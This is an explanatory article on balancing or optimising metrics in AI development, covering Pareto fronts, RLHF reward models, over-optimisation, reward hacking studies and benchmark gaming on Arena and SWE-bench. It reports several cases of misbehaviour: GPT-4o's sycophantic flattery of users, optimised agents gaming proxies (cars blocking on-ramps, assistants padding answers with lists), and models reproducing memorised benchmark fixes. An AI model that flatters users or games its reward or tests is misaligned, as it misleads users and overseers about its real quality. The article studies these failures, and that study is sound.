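# Optimising one metric or balancing several in AI development: when balancing fails

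## One metric or several: the basic ideas

People who build AI systems want many things from them. A chat assistant should answer questions well, refuse to help someone commit a poisoning, make no more mistakes for one group of users than for another, and use an acceptable amount of electricity. Developers use metrics, which are numbers they record, to train a model and to choose which version to release. The simplest approach is to optimise one metric, which means improving it as much as possible. Developers can also keep several metrics and try to balance them.

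With a single metric, everyone on the team can see which of two models is better, because it has the higher score. But a single metric leaves out anything it wasn't designed to measure. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) argues that too much emphasis on metrics leads to gaming and short-sightedness, and its remedy starts with using a slate of metrics. Several metrics leave less out, but two models can then each be ahead on a different metric, and the team needs a way to choose between them. When does balancing metrics work, when does it fail, and when would a developer do better with just one?

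### Four candidate models

A small example with invented numbers introduces most of the vocabulary. A developer has trained four versions of a chat assistant and can release only one. The team has measured each version's usefulness (the share of answers that test users rated helpful), harmful answers (per 1,000 risky requests), error gap (the difference in error rate between the best-served and worst-served groups of users) and energy use per query. Lower is better for every measure except usefulness.

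| Candidate | Usefulness (%) | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Error gap (points) | Energy per query (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 12 | 6 | 3.0 |
| B | 84 | 4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| C | 82 | 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| D | 75 | 3 | 2 | 0.8 |

An *objective* is something that a developer or organisation wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here the objectives are for the assistant to be useful, safe, fair and cheap to run. A *metric* is a number that someone records and can optimise, such as any column of the table. It is easy to mistake one for the other. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who confuse a criterion with its metric risk being unable to ask whether the metric was any good.

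A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for an objective that is hard to measure. The usefulness column is a proxy because the developer wants the assistant to help people over months of real work, but the team only has ratings from test users who had just read the answers. Energy per query is much less of a proxy, since a meter can measure it almost directly. The distinction matters because optimising a proxy far enough can worsen results on the objective itself, a failure called over-optimisation.

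Now compare B with C. B is more useful, gives fewer harmful answers and uses less energy, and the two tie on the error gap. In the standard term, B *dominates* C: it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The developer can drop C without deciding anything about priorities. (Note that C does not have the worst score in any column. D does, on usefulness, and D stays.)

Choosing among A, B and D is harder. A is the most useful and the worst on everything else, D is the least useful and the best on everything else, and B sits between them. None of the three dominates another. Together they form the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved on for one objective without losing on another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues explain the difference between one metric and several in terms of ordering in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning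 and Planning* (2021). One metric gives a complete ordering, so any two options either tie or one is better. Several metrics give only a partial ordering, so picking the best option takes extra information about priorities.

Even dominance is a little uncertain with real measurements, because scores vary between runs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, cites results from the open model project Olmo 3, where most evaluations had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points when the team kept the test setup the same. With that much variation, B's two-point lead over C in usefulness could be noise.

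To choose among A, B and D, the developer could use a *weighted sum*, multiplying each metric by a weight, adding up the results and picking the highest total. Suppose the developer adds one for each point of usefulness, then subtracts one for each harmful answer, one for each point of error gap and two for each watt-hour. Then A gets 90 − 12 − 6 − 6 = 66, B gets 71, C gets 67.2 and D gets 68.4, so B wins. If the developer triples the weight on the error gap, D wins with 64.4 to B's 61. If the developer instead cuts the weight on harmful answers to a quarter, A wins by 75 to 74. C can't win because B scores higher than C with any positive weights.

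Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, give the general form used for language models. With K objectives, the total is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where each r is the score for one objective (helpfulness, say, or harmlessness, or humour) and each w is its weight. The weights are zero or more and sum to 1. Dividing the weights in the example by their total would meet that condition and leave the ranking as it was. Xu and colleagues object that fixed weights are too inflexible for users who want different things, and there is a geometric limit as well, since some points on a Pareto front can be out of reach of every choice of weights.

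A *constraint* is a limit that an option must meet, whatever it scores on other metrics. If the developer accepts at most 5 harmful answers per 1,000, A is ruled out however useful it is, whereas in a weighted sum its usefulness could make up for its harmful answers. B is the most useful of the remaining candidates. With a limit of 3, only D is left. Somebody still has to choose the limit, just as somebody had to choose the weights.

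### Three situations with the same name

"Several objectives" can mean that one person has several aims, that several people have different aims, or that a team has several imperfect measures of a single aim. These situations go wrong in different ways and need different remedies.

A single person can have several aims. Hayes and colleagues give the example of someone operating a reservoir with a power plant, who wants to produce electricity, supply irrigation and avoid floods. Such aims do not always conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) examines when a single language model can satisfy two objectives jointly and when the pair requires a trade-off. When aims do conflict, the right balance depends on what the person cares about, and a common failure is that nobody found this out. Hayes and colleagues complain that an engineer who fixes the reward in advance is guessing at the preferences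 of whoever should be deciding, which for a reservoir might be a government. The person may also have no rate at which they would trade one aim for another. Many philosophers who hold that there are several basic values also hold that some of them cannot be traded off against each other.

The problem changes when several people have a stake in the same reservoir. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the growing season. People on the shore want the lake to stay within a certain range, to prevent flooding and keep it usable for recreation. Each side may know exactly what it wants, and the operator's own reflection will not make them agree, so they need a procedure that both can accept.

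*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which is about building AI for people with differing values, defines the two situations separately. A "commensurating function" turns a model's scores on several objectives into one number. A "welfare function" does the same for the utilities of a group of people, called a jury. The arithmetic looks similar, but the dangers the paper lists for the welfare function are political. A majority can override everyone else, or, if the rule adds up utilities, a few fanatics can swing the total. One person's 7 out of 10 may also mean something different from another's.

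When several metrics measure the same aim, there is no trade-off to balance. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) covers explainable AI, which tries to explain to people why a system produced its output. Researchers in this field have multiple metrics for the same desirable property of an explanation, such as fidelity, and these metrics can lead to different conclusions. The paper draws on eleven surveys of the field and finds that researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret such disagreements. They should, because a disagreement is a sign that at least one metric is missing something.

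Adding metrics helps when their errors differ. If they all miss the same problem, their agreement does harm by giving people false confidence. Reporting every metric doesn't spare a team from choosing among them, because somebody still has to justify which ones count. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) makes this point about fairness, where some reporting schemes include every possible metric.

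Teams can easily confuse these situations because the same calculation can appear in all of them. Suppose two scores are 90 and 50, and a team reports the average, 70. If the scores measure two aims of one person, 70 represents a trade-off that she may or may not accept. If they measure the satisfaction of two people, 70 describes neither of them, and the one at 50 has grounds for complaint. If they are two measurements of the same thing, 70 might be a better estimate than either, unless one measurement is faulty, in which case the team should fix it rather than average it in.

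### How a language model learns from human preferences

Much of the evidence on balancing comes from large language models. Developers first pretrain these models, which means training them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. In an example from Lambert, a pretrained Llama model completes the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, but then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights.

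Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to turn such a model into an assistant. The classic method, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model, has three steps.

1. Developers fine-tune the model on good examples of questions and answers, so that it learns to answer at all.
2. They collect human comparisons. People see two or more answers to the same prompt and say which is better. From these judgements the developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single score, to predict which answers people prefer.
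3. The assistant model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is the *reward*, the number that this kind of training raises.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts in the second step and 31,000 in the third.

In the usual reward model, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). This is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities.

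The reward is a proxy twice over. The reward model estimates what the raters would choose, and the raters stand in for the eventual users. Lambert's verdict is that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the assistant does in use. For that reason developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts away from its starting point:

reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

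The larger β is, the closer the model stays to where it began and the less it can change to raise its score. So even the standard method with a single reward model optimises a weighted sum of two terms.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger signal than human judgement for mathematics and programming: whether the final answer matches the known one, or whether the code passes its tests. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, removes the guesswork about what raters like, but passing tests is still a metric, and tests can miss errors.

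### Where the metrics come in

Developers choose metrics at four points: when they set the training reward, evaluate the trained model, decide whether to release it, and set the company's overall target. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first three unusually plainly because the company was explaining a mistake.

In training, OpenAI combines reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules for model behaviour, and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The company then tests each candidate model on questions in areas such as maths, coding and chat, which it describes as a proxy for usefulness. It also runs safety evaluations before release, and some of these act as constraints because they can block a launch. Staff also talk to the model, and a small number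 of users try it in an A/B test that compares their ratings and usage with those for the existing version.

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o went through all of this and came out sycophantic. It flattered users and went along with their doubts, anger and impulses. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Results on the test sets looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the test-set and A/B results. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

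Here, several measures all missed the same problem, and the only warning came from people whose judgement was not a metric. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. In the terms used above, this made such problems constraints rather than factors to weigh against others.

The company's overall target shapes all these choices. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success and puts more weight on whether people leave having done what they came for. OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Helping people do what they came for is an objective that is hard to measure. Return visits are easy to count, but people may come back because the assistant helped or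 out of habit, and the count is the same either way. A company that considers both has to decide what to do when they conflict, which is one reason some writers on management want a company to have a single objective.

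## Why a single metric fails when it is optimised hard

A company with a single target doesn't have to choose between conflicting metrics, but it is subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern form of the law to Keith Hoskin in 1996, and many of the ideas behind it to earlier work, including a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy.

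Answer length shows how this happens. Suppose that longer answers are usually better because they contain more information, and that a reward model learns this from people's comparisons. Its scores are accurate for answers of ordinary length. But training pushes the assistant towards answers longer than any the raters compared. The reward model, which stays the same throughout, gives these answers higher and higher scores as they get longer, although readers would now prefer something shorter. Gao and colleagues report the same pattern in other experiments.

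There is a milder version, in which the proxy is just noisy. If a score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a bell curve, then the expected gain in quality is

gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. That is disappointing, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. So this kind of noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls, and something like the length problem has to be involved.

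### What happens to the things a metric leaves out

Even a metric that perfectly measures everything it covers can do damage because of what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives a machine a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

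Their first result is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Suppose the machine stopped with some omitted attribute above its floor. It could still score higher by reducing that attribute slightly and moving the freed resources to one that the proxy counts, so the process would not have settled.

In an example with invented numbers, a team has 12 units of effort to divide between helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The value of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The team's metric is the value of helpfulness plus the value of accuracy, and it leaves out safety. At the start, most of the effort goes to safety.

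| Helpfulness | Accuracy | Safety | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

In the first three rows, true value rises with the metric. After that, true value falls while the metric keeps rising, so the metric column alone doesn't show where the decline began, and the team finishes worse off than it started.

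This metric already balances two objectives. The theorem applies to any score that leaves out something people value, so even a weighted sum of twenty metrics can fail in the same way if it omits a twenty-first thing that matters.

The square roots matter because, if value were the sum of the three amounts, every row would be worth 12 and neglecting safety would not reduce it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result needs a condition of this kind. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which happens when returns diminish enough or further gains require enough extra resources. If an attribute the proxy omits can also fall low enough, optimising the proxy eventually pushes the person's value below any given level. In the table, value stops falling at 4.90 only because safety cannot go below zero.

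The paper also considers having the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, but someone would have to identify those attributes, and failing to do so was the original problem. Another remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the machine doesn't waste resources and works slowly enough for the person to react. In the example, the person would have to notice around the third row that another unit of safety was now worth as much as another unit of anything else.

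### Measuring the rise and fall

A developer can't use the theorem to work out how soon the turn will come. Measuring that would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised an assistant against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

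They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the assistant writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far the result had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they diverge. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the results:

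- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model scores zero, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, a is how fast quality improves at first and b is how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. Under reinforcement learning the peak comes proportionally earlier, at about 37% of the distance at which the score returns to zero, compared with half for best-of-n. The proxy's score keeps rising long after the gold score has peaked.

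The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still predicted the results well when they tested it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the amount of data. A larger assistant gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

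Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on people's comparisons, but they also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

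*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why weakening the penalty is dangerous. Ideal training multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by one point, that error alone multiplies the answer's probability before rescaling by about 2.7 when β is 1, 148 when β is 0.2, and 22,000 when β is 0.1. Small reward-model errors that do little harm under a strong penalty can therefore determine which answers the model gives under a weak one.

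The gold-model experiments probably understate the problem, because they leave out the gap between what raters choose and what users want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and said their scaling laws might break down for systems that could.

### Defining reward hacking

Reward hacking is hard to define precisely. A bad result from optimising a metric hardly counts as hacking if the metric was useless to begin with. If the test is whether optimising a proxy can ever go wrong, almost every proxy fails, because the only completely safe one is the true reward on a different scale.

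*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving or an assistant's behaviour before reinforcement learning. A metric counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that come up under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a system optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

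One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true reward is short commutes for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the optimised cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely and raised average speed while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in normal traffic did not reveal the problem.

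Laidlaw and colleagues also propose penalising departure from the base policy, but their penalty compares the situations that the trained policy and the base policy end up in, whereas the standard penalty compares their choices at each step. An insulin controller that gives slightly too little at every step would incur only a small standard penalty, even though the patient's blood sugar drifts far out of the healthy range. According to their theory, the strength of the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward. That factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5.

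The table shows the *true* reward in their four realistic environments, where higher (or less negative) is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with the new penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
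| Chat assistant | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Without the penalty, every system did worse than if nobody had optimised anything. With it, every system beat the base policy. But a penalty can't supply information that the proxy lacks. In the pandemic simulation the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the result stayed far below what training on the true reward achieved. (The chat assistant has no figure in the last column because its "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the team found that enough optimisation could hack that too.)

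Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, but in practice a developer cannot see the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and try a more cautious method. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

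Compared with the earlier method, this improved the worst-case score in traffic from about −19,600 to −268, but the true reward fell from 16.9 to 12.7. For the chat assistant, the worst case improved from −1.84 to −0.10 and the true reward fell from 8.3 to 5.4. In the pandemic simulation the true reward rose from −1.0 to 1.3, and in insulin dosing it rose slightly. (Liu and colleagues scale rewards differently, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.) The worst-case gains are expected, since the method trains against the same family of reward functions used to test it. The more useful finding is that this protection sometimes lowers the true reward. A developer also has to guess the correlation, and Liu and colleagues used values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the environment.

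They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It kept nearly all of the true reward in traffic (16.5) and did best in the pandemic simulation (3.7). Its worst-case advantage shrank when the test included features missing in training, which is another example of the omitted-attribute problem.

### Averaging several reward models

One remedy for a reward model's mistakes is to train several models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a version of the gold-model experiment. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In one setup, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to simulate the frequent disagreement among human raters.

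With best-of-n sampling, ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation, because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can pull up the average. Taking the lowest of the five scores or subtracting a penalty when they disagreed avoided this. Under reinforcement learning, these two methods also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed one twenty times as large, which reduced quality a lot.

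Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. At any one size, the 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on answers from an assistant trained with reinforcement learning, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

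In one task, summarising Reddit posts, ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining runs. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run reached 87.3%, and one whose members had separate runs reached 90%. These percentages may be too high, because the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The team found more reward hacking when it used an unrelated language model as the judge.

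Some hacks worked against every ensemble. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. The members of the ensemble rewarded the same hacks, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem.

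Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove why more members would not have helped. As an ensemble grows, its average score converges on the expected score of its members, and the random error shrinks with the square root of their number. If 25 reward models each have an independent error of about one point, averaging cuts it to about 0.2. But if all 25 also overrate lists by half a point, so does the average, and optimising against it will favour lists too much. Separate pretraining makes the errors more varied, but models that learn from the same human comparisons will tend to share the errors in those comparisons. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update had a shared blind spot of this kind.

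### When one metric is enough

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who optimises a single imperfect proxy mildly can expect a real improvement. But the developer can't tell from the proxy when to stop, and needs another measurement that training does not optimise, such as fresh human judgements.

Developers can also use those judgements to train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer covers the same distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it can only hold up to some number of rounds. Retraining also doesn't correct mistakes that the raters keep making.

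A proxy that is very close to the objective can be optimised harder, but only if "close" is defined in the right way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small error in the proxy can lead to complete failure. In its example, an agent gets a large reward once for reaching a final goal, followed by a long stretch with little reward. An intermediate step is useful only because it leads to the goal. If the proxy gives even a twentieth of the large reward for being at that step, the agent gets more reward by staying there forever and never reaches the goal.

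Computer-checked proof is probably the best current case for a single metric. An AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the rules. The metric is whether the checker accepts the proof. Length and a confident tone don't help a proof pass. The check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A developer can therefore optimise very hard, generating a million attempts and keeping the one that passes, and still have a valid proof. If the developer instead kept the answer that a reward model scored highest, that answer may well have the most inflated score.

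Even so, the checker only verifies a proof of the statement it was given. If someone mistranslates a theorem into the formal language, for example by including an assumption that nothing can satisfy, the system may prove something worthless and get a full score. People still need to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the proof. Acceptance also doesn't measure whether a proof is readable or teaches anyone anything. This matters to a mathematician who wants to understand why a result is true, but not to one who only needs to know that it is true.

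## How benchmarks and rankings steer what AI developers build

The metrics with the most influence on AI developers are public benchmarks and rankings, which are much easier to game than a proof checker. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and rankings are based on scores or votes. A public score can affect the whole industry because customers, journalists and investors use it to compare products, whereas a company's reward model affects only the assistants the company trains with it.

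At first, a benchmark usually separates good models from bad ones, so developers adopt it and quote their scores with each release. High scores then bring publicity and money, which gives developers a reason to release whichever version scores best and to train on material that resembles the test. Eventually, even if no developer cheats, users can no longer tell from the leading models' scores which one would serve them better. As Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a developer often finishes with several candidates, each best at different things, and a clear lead on a public ranking can determine which one it chooses.

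Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type in a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with essentially the same formula that reward models use.

A lot of money now depends on these votes. Arena's paid evaluation service reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026 (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena sells the service to AI developers and other businesses (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026), so its potential customers include the companies it ranks.

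### Testing many models and publishing one

Singh and colleagues examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and found that a few developers had tested many unreleased variants under aliases and could choose to publish only the best result. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 variants ahead of its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10. Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, then reached second place. This puzzled users, who didn't find it better than lower-ranked models. One possible reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

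Testing many variants raises the best measured score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1,200, and each measured score is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of 10 measured scores will be about 1.5σ too high, the best of 20 about 1.9σ and the best of 50 about 2.2σ.

The dispute is largely about how big σ is. Singh and colleagues report two gains from a simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20, which would need a σ of about 65 and 27 respectively. LMArena, which runs the ranking, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5. On the usual scale for such scores, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of votes, and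 a lead of 100 points means 64%.

The team also tried it on LMArena's real ranking. They entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but readers see the positions, and noise alone put one copy five places above the other.

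In a second trial, the team entered two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena's answer to such results is that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But "better" here means better at winning votes from Arena's visitors. Picking the top scorer is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and it carries the same risk of over-optimisation. Fresh votes will correct a lucky score, but they won't reveal a weakness that visitors never test.

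Arena also gives developers prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one model three times with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts where a language model judges the answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
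| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed about the same or dropped slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard involves no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, though that correlation might weaken for models tuned to Arena prompts. Access to the data was also uneven. The team estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%.

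Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine. The team wants LMArena to publish every score and cap private testing, perhaps at three variants at a time. LMArena instead made a weaker promise, to label a published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in if the developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. The new votes correct for luck, but the discarded scores remain secret.

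### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks look safer because software checks the answers, so scores don't depend on anyone's taste. Each task in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the code as it was before the fix and writes a change. The change passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and the other tests still do. The model never sees the tests. Engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks to find 500 good ones, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, once judged the remaining error rate to be relatively low.

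By early 2026 the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

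OpenAI audited tasks that models found hard, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is at least 16% of the 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives the earlier estimate as 5–10%. A model that solved everything except those 82 tasks would score 83.6%, and the leaders were already close to that. To score much higher, a model would have to guess what the hidden tests required or already know it.

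Some models had information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't specify, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the project adding it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. The tasks and their solutions were public, so they could easily have ended up in the training data by accident.

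OpenAI stopped reporting scores and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some flaws now raised scores because lax tests let incomplete fixes pass, but reviewers considered that the main problem in fewer than a tenth of tasks. If the audit is right, a model scoring 80.3% must also have passed some tasks that were too strict, unclear or misleading.

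Newer evaluations bring back human judgement. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers would have declined to merge many of these changes. Code can work and still be hard to read or maintain. For another benchmark, GDPval, professionals write the tasks privately, which lowers the risk that models have seen them. Trained reviewers then grade each piece of work as a whole. Human review costs more than running a test suite, and reviewers can disagree or favour polish, as do the raters whose judgements are used to train reward models.

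### Combining many tests into one index

An index that combines many benchmarks should be more reliable than a single benchmark, because a flaw in one test matters less and a developer has to tune for all of them to gain much. But the rule for combining the results can make the ranking unstable.

Suppose an index ranks two models by their average position across five tests. Model A beats model B on three tests and loses on two, so A leads. Then someone adds a third model, C.

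| Model | Position on tests 1–3 | Position on tests 4–5 | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before C joins | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| B, before C joins | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| A, after C joins | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B, after C joins | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

Including C in the ranking moves B ahead of A, although neither A nor B has changed. Nobody would choose C, because it is worse than B on every test.

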